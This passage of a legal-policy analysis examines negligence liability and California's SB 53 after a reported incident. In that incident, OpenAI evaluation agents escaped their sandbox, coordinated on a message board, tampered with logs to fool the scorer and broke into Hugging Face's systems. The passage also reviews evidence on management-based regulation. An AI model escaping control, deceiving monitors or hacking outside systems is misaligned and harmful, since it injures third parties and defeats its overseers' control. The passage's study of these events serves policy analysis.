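Hugging Face would find duty unusually difficult to establish, because negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses sue for negligence over income they lost because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face's costs of investigating the break-in and replacing stolen credentials look like purely financial loss too. It could argue that the agents damaged its servers by altering what ran on them, and a court might agree. If that argument failed, it would need an exception to the rule. If the agents had shut down a hospital's equipment and injured patients, duty would hardly be in dispute.

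OpenAI looks weakest on foreseeability. It knew by July 5 about a serious compromise inside its own network, and staff had connected suspicious activity to the same evaluation eight days earlier. The agents were being tested for hacking, so it was fairly obvious that they might next hack something outside. OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" and the first known case of a group of agents attacking someone without authorisation. It also points out that the agents used a previously unknown flaw, but a plaintiff need not show that OpenAI could have predicted the exact flaw.

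Experts had also discussed the danger for years. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the company's staff had worked on what happens when models can cheat their way through the infrastructure they run on. In 2025, Kierans and colleagues, one of whom worked at Hugging Face, warned that models used inside a company might establish themselves beyond its systems without regulators knowing.

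OpenAI's best reply is that, by its own account, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the message board when they made the July fixes. That might make those leaders less blameworthy, but it would help the company less. An internal team had noticed the board in May, and a jury could find the company careless for having no reliable way to pass such a warning on.

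OpenAI had a good reason to turn off safeguards that block hacking, because they would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure. This reason does not apply to monitoring that alerts a person without interfering with the model. After the incident, OpenAI ran the automatic review system it uses in its products on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. Running it during the evaluation would have used computing power and required staff to investigate false alarms, but OpenAI already had the system. A longer pause after July 5 would have delayed the research. Both burdens seem small next to the risk of hundreds of agents attacking outside companies.

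OpenAI has since added monitoring and tightened its network controls. California, like most states, does not let a plaintiff use later safety improvements to prove earlier carelessness, because doing so would discourage companies from making them. Hugging Face would therefore have to show that the precautions looked worthwhile at the time. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its lawyers would stress that it said this "with the benefit of hindsight".

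Causation looks easier to prove than in most AI cases. The agents reached the internet the day after evaluations resumed, so keeping them paused would have prevented the break-in that month. OpenAI could answer that the unknown flaw would still have been there when the pause ended, but a careful company would have used the pause to find out how far the agents had got and what they were telling one another. Monitoring might also have caught the agents between July 8 and July 11, before they entered Hugging Face's production systems.

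OpenAI could not avoid liability by blaming the agents, because AB 316 rules out that defence, but it could point to other people's mistakes. The agents used credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed on the internet, as well as flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. A court could reduce Hugging Face's compensation if its own carelessness had contributed to its loss. OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the users' mistakes, since it is foreseeable that some people will leave credentials exposed online.

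Overall, Hugging Face would have a strong case that OpenAI was careless and a much weaker one that negligence law covers its losses.

### What SB 53 required

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address ten matters, including catastrophic risk from "internal use" of the developer's models. Evaluating a model inside the company naturally counts as internal use. SB 1047 had exempted training and evaluation from some of its duties, but this part of SB 53 has no such exemption. OpenAI's framework therefore probably had to address this kind of testing, to the extent that the testing created a catastrophic risk.

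That qualification gives OpenAI an argument. The break-in was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is a type of conduct SB 53 lists, but it caused far less harm than the law's threshold. The legal definition concerns what could foreseeably happen, so the Attorney General could say that agents able to break into Hugging Face could also have attacked something far more dangerous. Even if he were right, the law would have required OpenAI only to describe its approach and follow it. OpenAI would not have had to stop the evaluation on June 27 unless its framework required that.

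Developers must also report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering one.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, because the damage was far below the threshold |
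| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Control was lost, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception | Arguable |

The clause on deception is the only one that might apply. According to METR and Redwood, the agents put a great deal of work into tampering with the logs of their own actions so that the scorer would accept their solutions as honest. The state could call this deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that fooling a scorer is cheating on a test, that breaking through a network barrier involves no deception, and that neither shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The first two claims are reasonable, but the third is hard to accept given the 700 agents that joined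 an attack on another company.

SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which was designed to test hacking. KQED therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the act expressly excludes this type of evaluation. KQED also reports that the act did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, but if the event did qualify, the company had until August 4 to report it, counting from July 20. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly on July 21, and a spokesperson said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but neither is the same as filing a report under the act.

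The legislature could easily have covered this incident. An analysis published by the California Legislature in September 2025 lists the late changes made to satisfy opponents, including one that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary of the act, identifies the requirement of death or bodily injury as one of those amendments. Without it, losing control of a frontier model would have been reportable even if nobody was hurt. The same round of changes removed companies' risk assessments for internally used models from public disclosure. The state receives summaries in confidence, so even a summary that covered this danger would not have warned Hugging Face.

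### Inquiries, lawsuits and a request from OpenAI

Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and officials in other states told the company to preserve documents. A coalition of 15 states accused OpenAI of operating an experimental model without adequate safeguards, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a statement from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The statement says OpenAI "released" the model, which is misleading if it means a public release.

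California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also had authority under a 2025 agreement with OpenAI. He had approved the company's corporate restructuring on binding terms that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays POLITICO's reporting. OpenAI could drop a promise in its SB 53 framework by publishing a new version of the framework, but it cannot drop the agreement's commitments that way.

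On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued over the break-in, asking the San Francisco Superior Court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without permission. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the group seeks no damages and claims a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

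The suit uses the Unfair Competition Law to enforce California's anti-hacking statute instead of claiming negligence, so it does not depend on recovering Hugging Face's financial losses. But LASST has to prove more about what OpenAI's people knew than it would in a negligence case. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". The decision not to stop the evaluation on June 27 supports the claim that they ignored a warning. It is weaker evidence that they knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that agents would enter another company's servers two weeks later.

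OpenAI responded to the criticism partly by asking for a stricter law. In August its global affairs team called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety" and asked California to amend it, Engadget reported. The proposed amendment would require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for attacks on other organisations, a duty that closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. It would also benefit OpenAI, which was already building such monitoring, because competitors would have to pay for it too.

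The amendment could change private lawsuits as well as public enforcement. A duty to monitor would be a specific precaution that a legislature chose to protect outside organisations, which is the kind of rule section 14 of the *Restatement* covers. If a developer ignored the rule and its agents broke into a hospital's network and injured patients, the patients could cite the lack of monitoring and ask the court to presume carelessness. They could not easily do that with a framework in which the developer had only described its approach.

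## Whether written plans make developers safer

Legislators require safety plans to prevent disasters, not to help courts assign blame afterwards. Several critics of SB 53 doubt that its plans will prevent much, because they expect companies to produce the documents and go on running the same risks. The law's record cannot yet show whether they are right. California's requirement took effect only in January 2026, it covers a handful of companies, and the catastrophes it addresses have not happened. But other industries have worked under planning laws for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

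### Describing safety without demonstrating it

A company can satisfy SB 53 by describing its precautions, whether or not they work. This is the main objection to the law in *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a January 2026 essay from Stanford Law School. SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment, prescribe any test, or stop a company from releasing a model that fails the company's own tests. The essay concludes that such a law would not have prevented Chernobyl and creates "an appearance of regulatory oversight."

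The essay grades SB 53 against four of the AI Life Cycle Core Principles, a set of 37 principles for overseeing AI. SB 53 gets 2 out of 5 each for governance, safety and accountability, and 1 out of 5 for data stewardship, an average of 1.75. A companion piece, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, rates the law on ten principles using a different, four-level scale. It finds "partial" alignment on three (security, transparency and cooperation), "vague" alignment on five, including safety and accountability, and none on data stewardship and explainability.

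These scores deserve little weight. SB 53 loses marks for ignoring the quality of training data and the intellectual property in it, which have little to do with mass casualties. Without the data stewardship score, the essay's average would be 2. The essay also leaves the duty to follow the framework out of its list of SB 53's main obligations, although that duty commits developers to do what their frameworks describe. And it claims that no current model reaches the 10^26 threshold. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful had passed it by July 2026 and cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

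The underlying criticism is still sound. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to have outside chemists test each model before the chief executive decides whether to release it. The chemists get the model to produce a usable recipe for a nerve agent. The chief executive reads their findings, releases the model anyway, and publishes an accurate summary of the test. The developer has complied with SB 53 because it followed its framework and told the truth.

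Defenders of the law can reply that nobody knows how to demonstrate that a frontier model is safe, so if California had demanded proof, it would have had to ban every such model or accept proof that meant little. That is a good answer to anyone who wants certainty, but it doesn't address the chemists' test, because a legislature needs no new science to forbid the release of a model that has failed a test its own developer chose. Such a rule would give developers a reason to choose easier tests. The people drafting it would have to deal with that problem, but the problem doesn't justify having no rule.

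Stanford Law School also compares SB 53 with earlier disclosure laws. Financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008, and nutrition labels have not ended obesity, though both may still have done some good. A better reason for doubt is that disclosure depends on readers acting on what they learn. A diner who sees a bad hygiene rating eats elsewhere because she could get sick. A firm that buys a coding assistant has much less reason to switch when it reads that the model might help a stranger poison a town, because the firm is no more likely than anyone else to be the victim.

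### Trust without much verification

In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against using SB 53 as the model for a federal law. The group accepted that SB 53 lets the public and independent experts criticise what companies do. But it pointed out that the state has no systematic way to find out whether companies keep their commitments, and must rely on press reports, employee tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group expected the state to act only in fairly egregious cases.

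This criticism is awkward for the law's supporters because they describe the law as a system of verification. The phrase "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safety measures and the state checks their claims, comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto. But in a passage that Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes, the report warns that "transparency alone is insufficient", gives the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding despite the evidence, and calls for independent verification.

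Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who defend the approach, present SB 53 as giving government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. That fits the idea better than the statute, which does not require anyone to inspect a developer's records. They partly concede this when they write that California still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to test models and check companies' work. They don't regard SB 53 as the final step in regulating advanced AI.

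Illinois will require audits of frontier AI developers starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that if a company discovers that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 "contains no requirement to mitigate that risk in any way". This is slightly too strong, because a framework must describe how the company applies mitigations, and a company that promised to withdraw a dangerous model would have to do so. But if its framework leaves the decision to the chief executive, as the invented Company C's does, the law requires nothing more, and it gives no official the power to order a withdrawal.

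The federal government intervened in 2026 without a statute designed for the purpose. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, describes the episode in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which he presents as his own view and not the company's. By his account, the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and then OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is still reasonable. A government that believes a catastrophe is close will probably act whether or not a legislature has given it a procedure, and without a procedure a careful company has no way to show that its model should stay available.

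### What California's legislators gave up

According to the San Francisco Public Press, SB 53 was at its strongest in July 2025. A committee weakened it on August 29, and further amendments on September 5 made dozens of deletions and additions. The changes removed independent auditing, one of the main recommendations in the governor's expert report. Senator Wiener's communications director said that Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits and why, a spokesperson said the office was "unable to answer these questions".

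The *California Tech Legislation Roundup* from EPIC, a privacy group, likewise notes that legislators removed several testing and safety requirements. On this account, SB 53 requires little more than documents because the companies and their allies resisted anything else.

The newspaper's reporting supports most of that account but not every detail. The September amendments also widened the law by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. The article calculates that a $1 million fine for a disaster with 50 victims is $20,000 a life. But the fine is a penalty for violating the act, not compensation, and victims could still sue for negligence. The article also cited New York as a state whose legislators had better resisted the lobbying. Three months later, Governor Hochul proposed replacing New York's bill with wording taken exactly from California's, and legislators won back only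 some additional measures, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) gives another explanation for the weaker bills: several states' bills moved from liability towards transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. After a governor vetoed the stronger version, Wiener told a Republican colleague that the new bill was "very light touch". He argued that doing nothing threatened innovation more, because a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction.

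Whether Wiener's bargain was good depends on whether the weak law leads to a stronger one or takes its place. The evidence so far favours Wiener. Illinois copied most of SB 53 and restored the audit requirement within a year, and Mondaq reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill as one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country. Nobody knows whether Illinois would have required audits without California's example, but a second veto in 2025 is unlikely to have helped.

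### The cost of the paperwork

Industry groups make the opposite complaint, that the new duties are expensive and achieve little. In October 2025 the trade association CCIA opposed adding compulsory audits to New York's act, saying they would bring "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". It noted that the European code lets developers use internal assessments in some cases.

CCIA was criticizing audits, not plans, but its argument could apply to both. CCIA and Stanford Law School both argue that the procedures do not make models safer, but Stanford wants enforceable standards, while CCIA wants fewer obligations.

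Written plans cost little relative to the revenue of the companies that must write them. Suppose writing and updating the plan, preparing the reports and paying the lawyers cost $5 million a year, an invented and fairly generous figure. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, that is about 1% of revenue. For OpenAI, whose annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, it would have been about 0.025%.

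A larger burden may be the time that written plans take from the people who understand the models. A company has a limited number of engineers who can judge whether a biological test is meaningful, and writing a document for the California government takes them away from testing. That matters if the document is useless, but hardly at all if writing it improves the tests. So the complaint about burden, like the complaint about formal compliance, depends on whether writing the plan improves testing.

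Ball writes that one group in and around the Trump administration considered state transparency laws a bigger threat than the catastrophic risks those laws addressed. He argued against that view when he worked in the White House and calls it a mistake. The events of summer 2026 make the view hard to defend.

### What publication can achieve

Defenders of written plans usually argue that publishing a plan prompts others to act, not that the plan itself makes a model safe. thezvi, who saw publicity as SB 1047's main contribution, expected outsiders to warn a company about faults in its plan and then apply public pressure if it ignored them. In a dire case the Attorney General would ask a court for an injunction, and after a disaster the plan would serve as evidence.

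SB 53 keeps the early steps of this sequence but not the injunction, so the Attorney General has to use another law to seek one, as Rob Bonta did when he sued OpenAI. The early steps have worked to some extent. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of skipping particular safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had specified in a published plan when it would use them. That dispute remains unresolved. Written policies can also serve as evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which he could not allege if the company had none.

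Supporters also value plans as a source of information for later laws. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that this was "evidence-generating policy" for a technology whose harms nobody could yet predict. Brookings gives the same rationale. The American Enterprise Institute generally favours light regulation, but in its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

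California's first year under SB 53 provides a modest test of this argument. The break-in at Hugging Face changed more minds in 2026 than any other event. The public learned about it from Hugging Face, OpenAI's technical report, and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. SB 53 required none of those publications. The proposals that followed, including OpenAI's request for a duty to monitor models during evaluation, responded to the incident and not to anything in a published framework. State officials may have learned more from the confidential summaries companies send them, but if so, they have not said what.

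Still, SB 53 shaped the debate because legislators could see which kinds of incident it had missed and propose adding them, which is easier than starting with no law. That is a benefit, though a smaller one than supporters promised.

### Laws that make companies plan

SB 53 is a management-based regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish from two older kinds. Suppose a government wants a paint factory to release less solvent into the air. Technology-based regulation would require the factory to install a particular filter. Performance-based regulation would limit how much solvent the factory releases and let the owner decide how to meet the limit. Management-based regulation would require the owner to study where the solvent escapes, write a plan for reducing the losses, and keep records, without prescribing the equipment or the result.

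Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries where firms differ too much for one technology to fit them all and where the government cannot easily measure the result it wants. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, because nobody can directly measure the probability of a catastrophe. It meets the first condition less well. The leading developers build rather similar models, but a fixed rule is still impractical because the models change every few months.

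The approach still requires active regulators. Coglianese and Lazer studied cases in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and found that it could work. But they concluded that regulators have to intervene at several stages of a company's work, and that people often disagree about what "good management" is. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe the government's role as directing firms to regulate themselves while keeping the power to oversee whether their internal management is adequate. SB 53 directs companies to regulate themselves but does not give the government that power. The Attorney General can punish a company for breaking its plan but cannot reject the plan as too weak.

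American meat plants are an example of the fuller version. Under a federal rule from 1996, each plant had to identify the points where meat could become contaminated, set a limit at each one, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record what it did whenever it missed the limit. Government inspectors worked inside the plants, and the Department of Agriculture also tested meat for salmonella, so a plant could fail because its meat was contaminated even if its plan was excellent. A court later restricted the department's power to shut a plant over the salmonella results alone, but inspectors still had the results. Company C has no inspector on its premises, and no state agency runs a test that could contradict the claims on its page.

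### Fourteen states and their toxic chemicals

The best statistical evidence comes from laws that made factories plan how to use and release fewer toxic chemicals. A factory had to review its production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. In Massachusetts, a state-certified planner had to approve the plan, but the factory did not have to carry it out. Formally, that requirement was weaker than SB 53's, which makes a company follow the plan it writes.

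In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Lori Bennear (2007) tested whether such planning laws worked. The laws don't specify how to reduce a risk or what result to achieve. Fourteen states had adopted them, so Bennear could compare plants there with plants in other states. She followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants through the 1990s, using the releases they reported to the federal Toxics Release Inventory. If releases fell more in the 14 states than elsewhere after the laws were adopted, the laws were a likely cause.

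Releases fell further in the states with planning laws, to roughly 30% below those of similar plants elsewhere. If a typical plant elsewhere went from 100,000 pounds of chemicals a year to 80,000, a similar plant under a planning law would have gone to about 56,000. Plants under the laws were also more likely to change their production processes so that they created less waste. The effect was statistically detectable for only about six years after a state adopted its law.

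Another study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in when states adopted their programmes and what the programmes contained, and also found strong evidence that the programmes can affect toxic releases. Both studies rely on figures that the plants reported themselves, and a working-paper version of the second study warns that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Part of the 30% may therefore reflect a change in reporting, but probably not all of it, because the plants also reported changing how they worked.

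These findings count against the simplest version of the formal-compliance charge. Factories wrote plans that nobody made them carry out, and pollution still fell, probably because planning made managers look for waste they had never noticed. An engineer who has to trace every gallon of solvent may discover that $50,000 worth evaporates each year from an open tank, and she would have reason to buy a $2,000 lid even if no regulator required it. That would also explain why the effect faded, since plants would gradually run out of such easy savings.

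Some AI precautions, like the lid, benefit the company that takes them. A developer that has to write down how it secures its models' weights may find an old account with a weak password, and closing it costs nothing and protects the company's most valuable property. Planning probably helps with such precautions even under SB 53. But in the earlier invented example, delaying a release by ten days cost $27 million in sales, and most of the benefit went to people outside the company. Nothing in Bennear's results suggests that writing a plan would make a company accept such a delay voluntarily.

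In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash considered environmental policy as a whole and thought that management-based strategies can produce good results and deserve more attention. But they thought the results were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to depend mainly on these strategies.

### When judges accept the procedure

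Plans could even do harm if courts came to treat them as proof of care. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed how this happened with employment discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Personnel departments responded with anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and training. These became common among large employers, and lawyers began to cite them in court as a sign that an employer was fair. Judges increasingly accepted this, often without asking whether the complaint procedure had helped anyone who complained.

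Edelman and four colleagues tested this account in a 2011 article, *When Organizations Rule*. In a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, they recorded when judges treated an employer's procedures as evidence of fairness without examining their quality. This deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little power and when judges had to rule on something they could not observe directly, such as an employer's motives. Edelman called the process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the companies subject to a law end up supplying its content.

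In 1998 the Supreme Court made part of this practice official in two sexual harassment cases. It gave employers a defence if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures they offered. The defence does not apply if the harassment led to a penalty such as dismissal or demotion. An employer can try to prove reasonable care with a written policy and a telephone number for complaints.

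Frontier AI has one of the features that encouraged deference, which is that a judge can't observe the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. A twenty-page framework with a safety committee may therefore look like the best available proof of care. If every developer has a similar document, comparing the documents will not expose a fault they all share. This is another reason to welcome the California legislature's decision to make an audit under SB 813 relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive.

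The other feature is less likely here. An employee who is refused a promotion usually sues alone and has to prove the employer's motive. After a mass poisoning there would be many victims, a state attorney general would probably support them, and nobody would dispute that something had gone badly wrong. Judges would examine the developer's plan closely. Edelman's finding is a more realistic worry in smaller cases, where one person with little money sues over a chatbot and the company presents its safety policy in its defense.

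### The Nimrod's safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct close to the fuel system. The danger had been part of the design for decades.

The safety case for the Nimrod fleet should have identified the danger to the aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft produced it between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. A safety case is the same kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind promises for its most capable models. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

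He found that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards it had listed "open" and about 30% "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. The ministry's team did not check the work properly, and QinetiQ approved it without reading BAE's reports.

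Safety cases can still be useful. Haddon-Cave found that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crew's deaths. He wanted to keep the practice but make the documents shorter, have the people who operate the equipment write them, and rename them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of trying to prove its absence.

AI developers could easily repeat the Nimrod team's reasoning. A company that has released ten models without a catastrophe may treat the risk assessment for the eleventh as a formality, even though the eleventh can do things the others could not. Having an independent adviser did not protect the Nimrod's crew, so the audits in Illinois will protect the public only if the auditors read what the company gives them and are willing to refuse approval.

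### What made plans work elsewhere

These cases suggest several conditions under which a required plan changes what a company does. Three of them depend on the law:

| Condition | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts check the company's work | No audit required | No audit required | Annual audit from 2028 |
| The plan has to meet a standard of adequacy | No | No | No |
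| Someone measures results separately from the plan | Barely, through incident reports | Barely, through incident reports | Barely, through incident reports |

The lack of measurements may be the hardest gap to fill. Bennear could count pounds of chemicals and meat inspectors could count bacteria, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety plan prevented. A state could still measure things that bear on the risk. For example, it could hire testers to time how long it takes to get dangerous advice out of each released model, and publish the results. If one company's safeguards lasted forty hours and another's lasted forty minutes, readers would learn more than they could from either company's framework. Incident reports could serve a similar purpose if they covered near misses, but SB 53 mostly requires reports only after somebody has been hurt.

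Plans also worked better when the precaution paid for itself and when the people writing the plan knew the operation and expected to find problems. A legislature can't do much about either condition directly, but it can protect employees who report what a plan leaves out. California and Illinois protect some of a developer's staff in this way, while New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

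The pollution plans also stopped having a measurable effect after about six years, and SB 53's annual review will not prevent this if developers only reconfirm last year's text. AI safety plans may stay useful slightly longer, because each new model brings new dangers to find, whereas a paint factory stays much the same.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill before Congress that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would go further than any of the three state laws. Licensed private bodies would judge whether a very large developer's framework, if followed, is adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. A very large developer is one with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years. This review would supply the standard of adequacy that the state laws lack. The bill would also allow emergency restrictions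 when a catastrophe is imminent, which would address the other complaint from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

This summary of the bill comes from the opinion newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, in which amuseonx warns that a shortage of assessors could work like a ban if, say, only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months. The bill requires a yearly federal study of the market for assessors, which would reveal such a shortage but not fix it. The risk seems worth taking for the few companies above the threshold, since they can withstand a delay better than anyone else. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. That would avoid the problem of a paid adviser, as in the Nimrod case, but would need expert staff that Ball thinks the government lacks. None of the federal proposals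 had become law as of late November 2026, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.
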